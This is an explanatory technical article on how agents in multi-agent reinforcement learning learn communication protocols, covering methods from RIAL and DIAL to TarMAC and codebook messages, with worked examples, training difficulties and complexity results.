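# Learned communication between agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning: efficiency, brittleness, interpretability and safety

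## What a learned communication policy is

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared world. An agent may be a car, a robot, a machine controller or a character in a computer game. At each step, it observes part of its surroundings and acts, and it sometimes receives a reward, a numerical score for how things turned out. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into an action. This rule is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network to increase the total reward.

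A learned communication policy is a rule for sending messages that an agent acquires through training. Most agents see only part of the situation (partial observability), so a message helps when one agent sees what another needs to know and both use the message in the same way. Engineers can write a message format in advance, or they can supply an empty channel and let training shape both what one agent sends and how the other responds. Much of the literature calls this second process emergent communication, and the resulting code of signals is a learned protocol. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) describes the typical experiment, in which the symbols have no prescribed meaning at the start and the agents come to agree on useful meanings during the experiment.

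### A crossing that one car cannot see

Suppose two cars, A and B, are on the same team. A can see a pedestrian crossing, but a parked lorry blocks B's view of it. Half the time there is a pedestrian on the crossing. B can drive on or brake. The team scores +1 if B drives on and the crossing is clear, −10 if B drives on and someone is on it, and 0 if B brakes.

With no message, driving on has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5, and braking scores 0. Choosing between them at random doesn't help, because driving on with probability p has an expected score of −4.5p. So B does best by always braking, even though nobody is there half the time.

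If A sends one reliable bit, B drives on when the crossing is clear and brakes when it is not, and the expected score rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. No arrangement can score higher, because B would do the same with a perfect view of its own. Decision theorists call the increase from 0 to 0.5 the value of information. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues, 2025), an overview of methods for sending only what helps with a task, traces the term to its original sense, the expected gain from reducing uncertainty before choosing an action.

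A message is useful only if it changes what B does. If B puts the chance of a pedestrian at q, driving on has an expected score of (1 − q) − 10q, or 1 − 11q, which beats braking only when q is below 1/11, about 9%. A message that leaves B 80% sure the crossing is clear gives B information but is useless here, because B should still brake.

The scores also don't determine which code the cars use. The cars can use 1 for "clear" and 0 for "occupied", or the reverse, and earn 0.5 as long as both follow the same convention.

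### The formal model

The standard mathematical model for a team like this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) lists its parts, and the crossing has an example of each.

| Part | Meaning | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The decision-makers | Cars A and B |
| States | The possible true situations, with starting probabilities | Occupied or clear, half each |
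| Actions | What each agent can do | B drives on or brakes; A has no move that matters |
| Transition function | The chance of each next state, given the present state and everyone's actions | The episode ends after B's move |
| Reward function | One score for the whole team | +1, −10 or 0 |
| Observations | What each agent can perceive | A perceives "occupied" or "clear"; B always has the same blocked view |
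| Observation function | The chance of each observation, given the state and actions | A's view is always right |
| Horizon | The number of steps | One, after a first look |
| Discount factor | A weight between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less | 1, since nothing comes later |

A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy for each agent. The best joint policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where γ is the discount factor. Each local policy uses the agent's whole history of observations and actions, because the latest observation can leave out something that still matters. For example, a car whose camera recorded a child running behind a van two seconds ago should still slow down when the child is out of view. Policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse, as Amato points out, though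 they do well enough in simple cases.

The model is much easier to write down than to solve. An agent's policy must specify an action for every history the agent might encounter. With two actions, two possible observations and five steps, there are 2⁵ = 32 full-length histories, which gives 2³² (over four billion) possible policies for one agent and 2⁶⁴ for a pair. The general problem is NEXP-complete, which means roughly that the time needed to solve it can grow doubly exponentially with its size. If every agent could see the full state, the same task could be solved in polynomial time. This is a large part of why people train such teams by sampling many episodes and accept a good joint policy instead of a provably best one.

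The basic model has no messages. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, add an alphabet of messages, a penalty for sending one, and a null message that carries no penalty and stands for silence. Each agent's local policy then consists of an action policy, which determines what it does, and a communication policy, which determines what it sends. Both depend on what the agent has observed and received so far.

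The crossing example changes slightly if sending a symbol reduces the team's reward by c. A can send one symbol when the crossing is clear and stay silent otherwise. A then sends a symbol half the time, so the team's average reward is 0.5 − 0.5c, which is positive as long as c is below 1. The reverse code, with silence for "clear", scores the same. It would be far more dangerous if messages could be lost, because a lost warning would look like "clear", but in this model every message arrives instantly. Goldman and Zilberstein explicitly assume instant delivery as a simplification. In *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) find that most existing methods still assume instantaneous, reliable communication with unlimited bandwidth, which real deployments rarely provide.

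Goldman and Zilberstein also assume that the agents already share a language. Research on learned protocols drops this assumption. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016), each agent picks an environment action and a communication action at every step, with no protocol given in advance. The communication action has no direct effect on the environment or the reward, so it can only be useful by influencing the behaviour of the agents that receive it.

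Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, a survey of some 400 works, write the current version of this set-up as three functions:

- mᵢ = fᵢ(oᵢ, hᵢ): agent i computes a message from its observation and its internal memory.
- cᵢ = gᵢ({mⱼ}): it merges the messages that arrive from other agents, for instance by averaging them.
- aᵢ ~ πᵢ(oᵢ, cᵢ): it draws an action from its policy, given its own observation and the merged messages.

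Strictly, the communication policy is f alone, but a protocol also includes how the receiver responds to messages. An engineer who studies car A's network can find out that it sends 1 when the crossing is clear, and still not know whether a 1 makes car B drive on or brake. That depends on B's network, which is trained together with A's.

### What is decentralised and what is not

Most systems of this kind use centralised training with decentralised execution, which *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) calls the most commonly applied scheme. One alternative is for a central computer to both train and control the agents. This gives it the most information, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. The other alternative is for each agent to learn on its own, which requires the fewest assumptions but gives up whatever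 a shared training phase could supply.

The middle approach lets the training algorithm use any available information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. A network called a critic takes in the full state and every agent's action, and estimates how good the combination is. That estimate guides the updates to each agent's own policy, which takes in only local observations and any messages the task allows. The critic is discarded after training.

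In the crossing example, A and B would be trained in a simulator that holds the pedestrian's true position. The critic can use that position to evaluate "A sent 1, B drove on", even though B could not see the pedestrian. On the road there is no critic, and B has only its blocked view and A's bit to act on.

The idea is older than deep learning. Amato traces it through planning research from 2002 back to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s, when it already seemed natural to work out a solution for the whole team and then give each member a part. As far as Amato knows, nobody has formally defined the idea, so it is easy to read too much into the word "decentralised".

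The scheme decentralises the choice of action at run time. Each car computes its own move from its observations and the messages it has received, and no central controller issues commands.

Much remains central. Training is central, and so is the code, since A and B give the bit the same meaning because one training process produced both. Often the agents are also copies of a single network. In one variant that Foerster and colleagues tested, every agent runs the same trained network and behaves differently only because its inputs differ. The agents also still depend on one another through the channel. Methods under this scheme do not generally need communication at run time, but a team that trained with messages has learned to rely on them. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* that the agents in CommNet, an early and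 influential design, can in principle run separately on copies of a shared network, but each needs instantaneous communication with all the others.

Some designs in the same survey go further and route every message through a central proxy, which merges what it receives and sends something back to each agent. It is hard to call these systems decentralised, because the proxy still operates at run time.

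*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) warns that the scheme still depends on central infrastructure during training, which may be infeasible in fully distributed settings or where privacy is critical. Two rival carmakers would have to train their fleets together, or at least give each other access to their networks, before they could rely on a shared learned code. Fleets trained separately might well learn to use the same signal with opposite meanings.

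### Engineered and learned protocols

In an engineered protocol, people specify a message's fields, their meanings and their timing before the system runs. A message from car A might carry the number of the crossing, the word "occupied" and a time stamp. An engineer can read the message in a log, test each field, and send the specification to another manufacturer.

The designer has to know in advance what belongs in the message. "Occupied" is enough for the toy crossing, but at a real one there may be a man at the kerb looking at his phone, or a cyclist who might or might not turn, and the designer has to decide which of these B should be told about and in how much detail. Training can avoid that decision, because it favours whatever changes B's score and lets the rest drop out. For Charalambous and colleagues, the main weakness of traditional protocols is that they waste bandwidth by treating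 all information as equally worth sending. Learning can also fit the message and the response to each other, whereas many standard architectures handle communication first and decisions afterwards.

Wittner compared 29 publications and reports significant improvements over fixed message structures when agents could learn continuous signals (vectors of real numbers). The comparison found no method that is best for every problem, so it supports only trying learned messages on a given task.

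A designer who uses a learned protocol mostly gives up the ability to inspect what the agents are communicating. Chen and colleagues write that learned messages are often opaque, and therefore hard to interpret, verify or reuse in another task. The messages are also closely tied to the environment and reward used in training, which makes them brittle when the team or conditions change. Chen and colleagues also fault hand-written protocols for brittleness and for scaling poorly. But when an engineered protocol fails, a designer can consult a document that sets out what the messages were supposed to mean, which a learned protocol lacks unless somebody reconstructs one afterwards.

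Agents built on large language models can write to each other in ordinary English. Chen and colleagues rate such messages as highly interpretable on the surface but uncertain at the level of control, because a person can read a message without knowing how it will affect what the receiver does.

In many systems, designers fix some parts of the communication and train others, and the survey by Zhu and colleagues has examples of most combinations. In one system, the designers fix who talks to whom and train the content. In another, each agent learns a gate that opens or closes its channel. In a third, a hand-set threshold blocks any message too similar to the last one. "Learned" may therefore describe the content of messages, their timing or their recipients, and evidence about one of these does not apply to the others.

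### Driving, robotics and factories

Charalambous and colleagues write that learned communication policies introduce "unpredictability and potential fragility". They single out autonomous driving, industrial automation and collaborative robotics, where machines move fast or work next to people, so a misread message can do more harm than in a computer game. Deciding whether to transmit can also affect a receiver's estimate of the situation, and through that the stability of the whole system. Because the learned policies are hard to interpret, it is hard to check that they are safe or even correct.

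The crossing shows how a good score can hide this. Suppose A's bit is wrong one time in twenty, in either direction. B's expected score from following it is 0.5 × 0.95 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.225. Always braking scores 0, so training on this reward would favour following the bit. B would then drive on with a pedestrian on the crossing once in every forty approaches. The penalty of −10 was meant to represent an injury, but the rewards from enough clear crossings offset it.

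## How agents are trained to communicate

At the start of training, the bit that car A sends at the crossing has no connection with what A sees, and car B has not learned to react to it. Training has to teach A what to send and B how to react. Foerster and colleagues proposed two ways to do this in 2016. One relies on reward alone. The other passes corrections from the receiver's network back to the sender's. The second was the most common approach by 2023, according to *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues, 2023).

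### RIAL: a message as one more action

Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) treats sending a message as an action, like braking. It uses Q-learning, in which a network estimates Q(o, u), the total future reward to expect after taking action u on observation o. After each step, training moves that estimate towards a target:

y = r + γ max Q(o′, u′)

This is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. In these experiments, agents picked the action with the highest estimate 95% of the time and picked at random the other 5%, so that they kept trying alternatives.

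A RIAL agent estimates the values of its environment actions and its messages separately, which reduces the number of outputs its network needs. With 5 actions and 16 messages, the network needs 5 + 16 = 21 outputs, whereas scoring every combination would take 5 × 16 = 80.

But the sender often gets no useful feedback. Suppose B ignores A's bit, braking on 97.5% of approaches and driving on at random in the other 2.5%. Whichever bit A sends, its average reward is 0.025 when the crossing is clear and −0.25 when it is occupied. A's reward estimates for the two bits can't usefully differ until B reacts differently to them, and B gains nothing by doing that until A's bit carries information.

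Agents can break the deadlock by chance, as they did in a three-agent riddle. With four agents, RIAL did no better than a team without messages unless the agents shared one network.

### DIAL: a message as a wire between networks

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) takes advantage of centralised training, during which both cars' networks run inside the same program. The algorithm can therefore connect A's output directly to B's input and let A send a real number, m. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, then calculates how B's error would change if m were slightly higher or lower. A therefore learns whether to raise or lower m, whereas RIAL only gives it a score for the message it sent.

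The real channel still carries only bits. DIAL therefore puts m through a unit that works differently in training and in operation:

- In training, m̂ = σ(m + n), where n is random noise and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
- In operation, m̂ = 1 if m is above 0, and m̂ = 0 otherwise.

Foerster and colleagues found the noise essential. Without it, A could output 0.5 for "occupied" and 3 for "clear". B would receive 0.62 and 0.95 and could learn to tell them apart, but in operation both would round to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 blurs values that close together, so training pushes them to opposite ends of the range. With a standard deviation above 2, only two values get through reliably, so the channel carries about as much information in training as it does in operation.

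### One DIAL update at the crossing

An example with very small networks makes the mechanism easiest to follow. A has one adjustable output for each view, m_clear and m_occupied, both starting at 0. B estimates the value of driving on as Q = b + w·m̂, where b starts at −5 and w starts at 1. Braking has a known value of 0, and the noise is set to zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

1. A sees a clear crossing and outputs 0. B receives σ(0) = 0.5, so its estimate for driving on is −5 + 0.5 = −4.5. It would normally brake, but this time it explores and drives on.
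2. The reward is +1 and the episode ends, so the target is 1. B's error is 1 − (−4.5) = 5.5, and the loss is the square of that, 30.25.
3. The derivative of the loss with respect to the received message is −2 × 5.5 × w = −11.
4. The logistic function has a slope of 0.25 at 0, so the derivative with respect to A's output is −11 × 0.25 = −2.75.
5. With a learning rate of 0.1, m_clear moves against the derivative, from 0 to 0.275.

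Suppose the crossing is occupied in a second episode and B again randomly chooses to drive on. The reward is −10, the error is −5.5, and the same steps move m_occupied to −0.275.

If the algorithm adds the changes from the two episodes together before updating, the changes to B's w and b cancel, so the first update changes only A, the sender. On the next pass B receives 0.568 for "clear" and 0.432 for "occupied", the changes to w no longer cancel, and w rises to about 1.15. B now responds more strongly to the message, which increases A's next correction. In operation, A's outputs already round to 1 for "clear" and 0 for "occupied", but B needs many more updates before it will drive on when it receives a 1.

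B's starting weight determined which code emerged. With w = −1, the same arithmetic produces the reverse code, and with w = 0, A gets no correction. Networks start from random weights, so separately trained fleets could end up with opposite codes.

RIAL would not learn from the same starting point. B estimates the value of driving on at −4 after a 1 and −5 after a 0. Both are worse than braking, so B brakes whichever bit A sends, and A gets the same reward either way. DIAL can use the slope of B's estimate before B's behaviour has changed. Foerster and colleagues prove a similar point for a game in which every message earns +1 or −1 equally often until the players have a code. Until then, RIAL's expected correction to the sender is zero, but DIAL's is not.

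Later researchers worked on the mismatch between training with real numbers and operating with bits. Rounding has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, so it blocks the correction. A straight-through estimator rounds the message sent to the receiver but computes the correction as if no rounding had taken place. The Gumbel-softmax method adds random noise to each symbol's score and replaces the hard choice of the highest score with a smooth approximation. Vanneste and colleagues combined DIAL's noise with straight-through rounding, so that the receiver handles bits from the first episode. Of the five methods they compared, only this one did not fail in any of their test environments.

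### CommNet: averaging what everyone sends

CommNet came out in the same year as DIAL and was built for teams whose size changes, such as cars entering and leaving a junction. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, did away with symbols altogether. Each agent's network has a hidden state h, a list of numbers that summarises what the agent has taken in. Agent j receives the average of the others' hidden states and uses it to update its own:

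cⱼ = (1/(J − 1)) Σ hₖ, summed over all agents k other than j

hⱼ ← f(hⱼ, cⱼ)

J is the number of agents and f is a network they all share. The agents can exchange messages more than once before they act. Averaging the messages works for any number of agents in any order. Because the messages are not rounded, gradients pass through the whole team during training.

However, agents can't tell from an average who sent what. Among twenty cars, one car's warning makes up a nineteenth of the average each of the others receives, and messages of +1 and −1 cancel out. Training can partly compensate by keeping unimportant messages small. In the junction game, many of the learned message vectors were close to zero.

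One of their experiments separates the effect of the design from that of the training signal. In each round, five agents drawn from a pool of 500 each had to pull a different one of five levers, knowing only their own identity numbers. When the researchers supplied the right lever for each agent during training, the team covered 99% of the levers. With reward alone it covered 94%, so the design could support a better code than the agents learned from reward.

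### IC3Net and SchedNet: when to speak and who may speak

CommNet assumes that all the agents want the same thing. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, wanted a method that also worked for rivals, who lose out if they broadcast everything they know. Their IC3Net gives each agent a gate g, which is 1 when it speaks and 0 when it is silent:

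cⱼ = (1/(J − 1)) C Σ gₖhₖ, summed over all agents k other than j

The learned matrix C converts the average into the receiver's input. An open-or-shut gate blocks gradients, so it is trained from reward with REINFORCE, which makes choices more likely when higher rewards follow them. Each agent also has its own reward, which makes it easier to see what its choices achieved.

IC3Net gives each agent a gate to control whether it discloses information to other agents. In one test, a stationary prey earned 0.05 per step until a predator found it, and it learned to stay silent. Predators that shared an interest in the catch left their gates open almost all the time. Singh and colleagues suggest fixing the gate open in cooperative tasks, which makes sense because the reward did not penalize communication. A designer who wants the gate to save bandwidth has to add a penalty for sending messages.

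Eight years later, *When to Communicate* (2026) criticises this gate as a black box because it learns from reward alone and does not explicitly represent uncertainty or disagreement between agents' beliefs. The paper proposes gating messages on a measure of how far those beliefs diverge.

Even when each agent has its own gate, many agents can still transmit at once, which is a problem on a shared radio channel. *Learning to Schedule Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2019) introduces SchedNet for channels on which only k agents can transmit at each step. Each agent has one network that encodes its message, one that selects its action, and one that computes a weight w for how important its current observation is. A fixed rule then selects which agents transmit, either Top(k), which takes the k agents with the highest weights, or Softmax(k), which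 draws k agents at random with probabilities proportional to eʷ.

The two rules can behave differently. In a predator-prey game with one far-sighted agent and three short-sighted ones, the far-sighted agent's average weight was 0.74, and the others' were 0.27, 0.26 and 0.26. With those weights, Top(1) always picks the far-sighted agent, while Softmax(1) picks it only about 35% of the time. The deterministic rule did better in the experiments.

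Choosing which agents speak is another discrete choice that blocks gradients. SchedNet handles this with a central critic that estimates Q(s, w), the value of a set of weights w in the true state s. The critic is a smooth function of the weights, so its gradient indicates whether each agent's weight should go up or down. The message encoders and action selectors learn together from a separate estimate of the state's value.

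Kim and colleagues also added turn-taking to a version of DIAL that had trained without it. Its agents then relied mostly on out-of-date messages and took longer to catch the prey than SchedNet's agents did. Agents that will have to take turns on a shared channel in operation should train under the same limit.

### TarMAC and graphs: whom to heed

With many agents, most messages are irrelevant to any given receiver. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, give the example of a search-and-rescue team, in which a report of smoke in the kitchen is useful to the firefighter and largely meaningless to the bomb-disposal robot. In their design, each message has two parts: a signature kᵢ, which describes whom the message is for, and a value vᵢ, which holds the content. Each receiver j computes a query qⱼ, which describes what it needs. The match between query and signature determines how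 much weight the message gets:

αⱼᵢ = exp(qⱼ·kᵢ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qⱼ·kₗ/√d)

cⱼ = Σᵢ αⱼᵢvᵢ

Here d is the length of the signature. Suppose B receives messages from A and two other cars, and also weighs its own message. If the scaled match is 3 for A's message and 0 for the other three messages, A's message gets a weight of e³/(e³ + 3), or 87%, and the others get about 4% each. CommNet would give the messages from A and the two other cars a weight of one third each.

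Nobody labels the right recipients. Every step is differentiable, so the signatures, queries and values all learn from the task reward.

In TarMAC, every agent broadcasts to every other agent, and each receiver uses attention to weight the messages it gets. The weights alone therefore save no bandwidth. They also always add up to 1, so a receiver must give weight to some messages even when none are relevant. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that TarMAC sometimes performed poorly or failed to train. Its remedy was to score each message separately with a logistic function, which allows all the weights to be low at once.

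The number of matches to compute also grows with the square of the number of agents, so ten agents need 100 scores per round and a hundred need 10,000. Graph-based methods reduce this number by treating agents as points and permitted messages as links between them. *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and Zhong, 2025) describes a general scheme that covers most of the designs so far. Each round encodes the messages, sets a table of links, G = f_topo(h), and then merges the messages. In the table, Gᵢⱼ = 1 if agent i has a channel to agent j.

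In this table, CommNet sets every entry to one. A closed gate in IC3Net sets the sender's row to zero, and SchedNet allows nonzero entries in only k rows. Newer methods learn individual links. MAGIC learns a directed graph, so A can send to B without B sending to A. G2ANet first keeps or drops each link, then weights the links it keeps. Zhang and colleagues add two terms to the training loss, one favouring compact messages and the other favouring messages that differ between agents, because near-identical messages waste bandwidth.

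Wittner points out that fewer links mean less computation, but distant information arrives later. In a line of ten cars that receive messages only from their neighbours, a warning from the front takes nine rounds of communication to reach the back. If each round takes a tenth of a second, a car at 50 km/h travels about 12.5 metres over the nine rounds.

### One protocol for several tasks

Until recently, researchers trained a separate communication protocol for each task. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-Task Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one set of networks on several tasks at once, such as StarCraft battles with teams of 3, 5, 8 and 10 units. Each agent observes a list of entities, such as allies and enemies, all described by the same features. An encoder turns a list of any length into a message of fixed length, so messages from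 all the tasks share one format.

A second network, used only in training, tries to predict the sender's action from its message. The encoder is rewarded when the prediction succeeds, which pushes messages to carry what the sender is doing as well as what it sees:

objective = task objective + β · E[log q(a | m)]

Here q(a | m) is the probability that the predictor gives to the sender's actual action, and β sets how much this counts.

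The method also scores every link and drops those below a threshold. Thresholds of 0.5 to 0.7 worked best, and 0.9 tended to cut off too much. But the formula, as written, uses both agents' messages to score a link, so the agents must exchange some information before they know which messages to drop. Pruning could therefore save less communication on a real radio link than the number of dropped links implies.

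The researchers tested the agents on the same tasks used in training, so the experiments show that one protocol can serve several known tasks, but not that it would carry over to a new one.

### Messages from a codebook

CommNet and TarMAC send lists of real numbers, which take up a lot of room. A list of 64 numbers at the usual 32 bits each comes to 2,048 bits. Vector quantisation shrinks this by giving all the agents the same learned codebook of K standard vectors. The sender finds the entry closest to what it wants to send and transmits only that entry's number:

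index = the k that minimises ‖z − eₖ‖

Here z is the sender's vector and eₖ is entry k. For example, if a codebook has the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector (0.8, 0.3) has squared distance 0.13 from the first and 1.13 from the second, so the sender transmits the index 1 and the receiver looks up (1, 0). With 16 entries, an index takes 4 bits.

Choosing the closest entry blocks gradients, as rounding does. The usual fix, described in *Learning to Collaborate by Grouping* (2023), is the straight-through trick, which copies the gradient for the chosen entry directly to the sender's original vector. Additional loss terms pull the entry and the vector together so that the copied gradient stays roughly accurate.

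Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, combine a 16-entry codebook with a learned gate. Their loss shows how many aims a current system juggles:

L = L_RL + λ₁L_VQ + λ₂L_IB + λ₃L_gate

The terms stand for the task, the fit between vectors and codebook entries, an information bottleneck (a penalty on how much a message reveals about the sender's observations), and how often the gate opens. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are 1, 0.01 and 0.001. The reward also subtracts 0.1 for every message, a penalty that IC3Net's cooperative agents lacked.

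One input to this gate is how much reward rose after earlier messages. A simulator provides that number automatically, but a deployed robot would need some way to measure it. Farooq and Iqbal tested the system only in a simulated search-and-rescue grid.

*AI Mother Tongue* (2025) notes that a larger codebook can express more but may make the protocol harder to learn. A codebook lists only vectors, so people can't use it to look up what a message means.

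### Why learning is hard

The sender and receiver have to improve together. If the receiver misreads a useful message, the message earns no reward and the sender learns to stop sending it. In all but the smallest tasks, there are too many possible protocols for the agents to find a matching one by chance. In the riddle that Foerster and colleagues used, players can leave each other only one bit, the position of a light switch. By their formula, each player in the ten-step, four-player version has 4⁸⁸⁵⁷² possible policies.

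Credit for a message also arrives late. In another of their games, two agents each see a handwritten digit and must tell the other which it is, one bit per step. Ten digits need four bits, so no reward comes until all four messages have gone out. RIAL failed to learn this game. DIAL solved it, because its correction to a message includes the effect on later messages as well as on the receiver's next estimate:

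μₜ = ∂(ΔQₜ₊₁)²/∂m̂ₜ + μₜ₊₁ · ∂m̂ₜ₊₁/∂m̂ₜ

ΔQ is the receiver's error, and μₜ is the total correction for the message sent at step t. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards.

Credit assignment means working out which choice deserves the reward. Vanneste and colleagues list several training signals that researchers have used for messages, and each has a drawback.

| Signal to the sender | How it judges a message | Drawback |
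|---|---|---|
| Team reward | By the score that followed | Mixes in everything else that happened |
| Receiver's gradient | By how a small change would affect the receiver's error | Needs access to the receiver's network in training |
| Critic's gradient | By how a small change would affect a central estimate of value | Only as good as the estimate |
| Counterfactual comparison | Against the other messages the sender could have sent | Needs estimates for messages nobody sent |
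| Influence bonus | By how much it changes the receiver's behaviour | Also pays for changes that do harm |
| Reconstruction | By how well the observation can be rebuilt from it | Takes no account of what the task needs |

As an example of the counterfactual comparison, suppose the crossing is clear, B already drives on after a 1 and brakes after a 0, and A sends 1 with probability 0.6. A's expected score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Sending 1 scores 1, which is 0.4 above the expected score, and sending 0 scores 0, which is 0.6 below it. Training uses these differences instead of the raw score, so A gets credit only for how much its own choice raised or lowered the score.

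As each agent learns, it changes the situation that the others are learning about. Q-learning normally stores old episodes and trains on them repeatedly. Foerster and colleagues had to switch this off because old episodes can mislead. If agent A once used 1 for "occupied" and now uses it for "clear", a stored episode teaches agent B the wrong response. In SchedNet, three components have to keep adjusting to one another. When the weights that determine whose messages arrive change, the action selectors have to adjust, then the encoders, and then the weights again. The multi-task method of Zhu and colleagues does store episodes, but it keeps the observations and regenerates the messages with the current encoder. This removes only part of the problem, because the stored actions are still responses to the old messages.

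Messages can also make the learning signal noisier. In *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025) study agents whose critics exchange messages during training but which send none in operation. They prove that the variance of the policy updates is never lower than with a central critic, whether or not the messages contain errors. Each update multiplies a critic's estimate by a direction of change for the policy. If the messages are partly random, the estimate varies with them even when the situation and the actions stay the same. For example, where a central critic always gives 4, a critic that relies on messages might give 2 or 6, equally often. The average is the same, but the individual updates are more scattered, so learning needs more of them.

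Their remedy is to subtract a baseline that depends on the message. If one message leads to estimates of 6 for driving on and 5 for braking, and another leads to 2 and 1, subtracting the average under each message leaves +0.5 and −0.5 in both cases. This preserves the difference between the actions, which is all the policy needs. A second term keeps the policies, which act without messages, consistent with the critics, which use messages. Both techniques improved learning in StarCraft and traffic-junction tasks. The proof does not cover teams that also send messages in operation, as the team at the crossing does.

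### Copying an expert and learning from recordings

Much of this difficulty comes from having to discover good behaviour and a good code at the same time. If good behaviour is already known, the agents only need to find the code. In *Decentralization of Multiagent Policies by Learning What to Communicate*, Paulos, Chen and colleagues (2019) started with an expert program that controls the whole team with full information, then trained agents with partial views to choose the expert's actions.

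Each agent computes a message and then an action. During training, all the agents form one large network with the messages as a narrow layer in the middle. Supervised learning adjusts the network until its actions match the expert's. Nobody specifies the messages, but they become useful because the agents cannot match the expert without them.

The expert would drive on when the crossing is clear and brake when it is occupied. Every training example would give B the right move, so B would not have to hit simulated pedestrians to learn to brake.

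The test case was a game in which defenders on a circle intercept incoming intruders. The researchers sampled 10 million game situations for each combination of team sizes and recorded the expert's choice in each situation. Each agent adds up the processed messages it receives, so the same network still works when a defender drops out.

The method needs an expert, and imitation alone gives the agents no reason to outperform that expert. It also works best when the team's combined observations reveal the full situation. Paulos and colleagues deliberately broke this condition by limiting each defender to a 180-degree view, so that some intruders were invisible to the whole team and messages could not make up for the missing information. An expert that sees everything never needs to slow down and look, so agents that copy it may not learn to do so when they are unsure.

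Training on recorded data seems a natural next step, since companies that run fleets of vehicles or robots have logs of them at work, but there is little research on it. Zhu and colleagues note that existing work on learning several multi-agent tasks from recordings does not model communication between the agents.

Learning a new communication code from logs is difficult because logs of a team that never used the code contain no evidence of how a receiver would respond to it. If the logs do contain learned messages, they record an old code and the old partners' responses to it. Imitation partly avoids this problem because it needs only what each agent observed and what a competent team did, and the agents can invent the messages themselves. But the logs would have to contain enough of the rare situations in which a message matters, and the agents could not test other actions.

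## What theory says about learned signals

The methods above search for a code by trial and error, with no guarantee of how good it will be. Some limits on what they can achieve can be proved mathematically and hold for any network or training method.

### The cost of finding the best joint policy

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that planning for a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, even with two agents. The theorem is about deciding whether any joint policy reaches a target score on average, given a full description of the task and a horizon shorter than the number of states. Finding the best policy is at least as hard as deciding this.

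NEXP is the class of problems that a machine could solve in exponential time if it guessed correctly at every choice, and the NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Provably, no polynomial-time algorithm solves them. If EXP ≠ NEXP, which is widely believed but not proved, they also need more than exponential time in the worst case.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether a board can be legally tiled, given some types of tile and rules about which tiles may touch. Each agent learns the position of one random square, but not the other agent's square, and must name a tile for it. Since the two squares might be neighbours, the agents can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both answer from the same legal tiling of the whole board. Twenty binary digits are enough to specify a board a million squares wide, so a short task description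 can require the agents to agree on a trillion tiles.

If the agents could tell each other their squares, they would only need to choose two tiles that fit together, which is easy. Much of the difficulty comes from each agent having to prepare for everything the other might have seen.

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) shows that when communication is free, no messaging scheme earns a team more reward than sharing all observations. A receiver that has the sender's full observations can work out what the sender would have sent under any other scheme, including one with silences or lies, and act as it would have under that scheme. A team that shares everything is equivalent to a single decision-maker that has all the observations and chooses all the actions.

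| What the agents observe | No messages, or messages with a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the full state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Their observations together reveal the state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Even together, they see only part of it | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| They observe nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |

P-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time. PSPACE-complete problems need only a polynomial amount of memory, but probably more than polynomial time. The crossing belongs in the second row because A's view determines the state.

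The results in the right-hand column depend on strong assumptions. Sending a message carries no penalty, and messages can contain a whole observation and arrive instantly and correctly. The agents forget nothing, and they all know the same model of the task and know that the others know it. Even under these assumptions, "polynomial" means polynomial in the number of states, and ten cars with a hundred possible positions each have 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, joint states.

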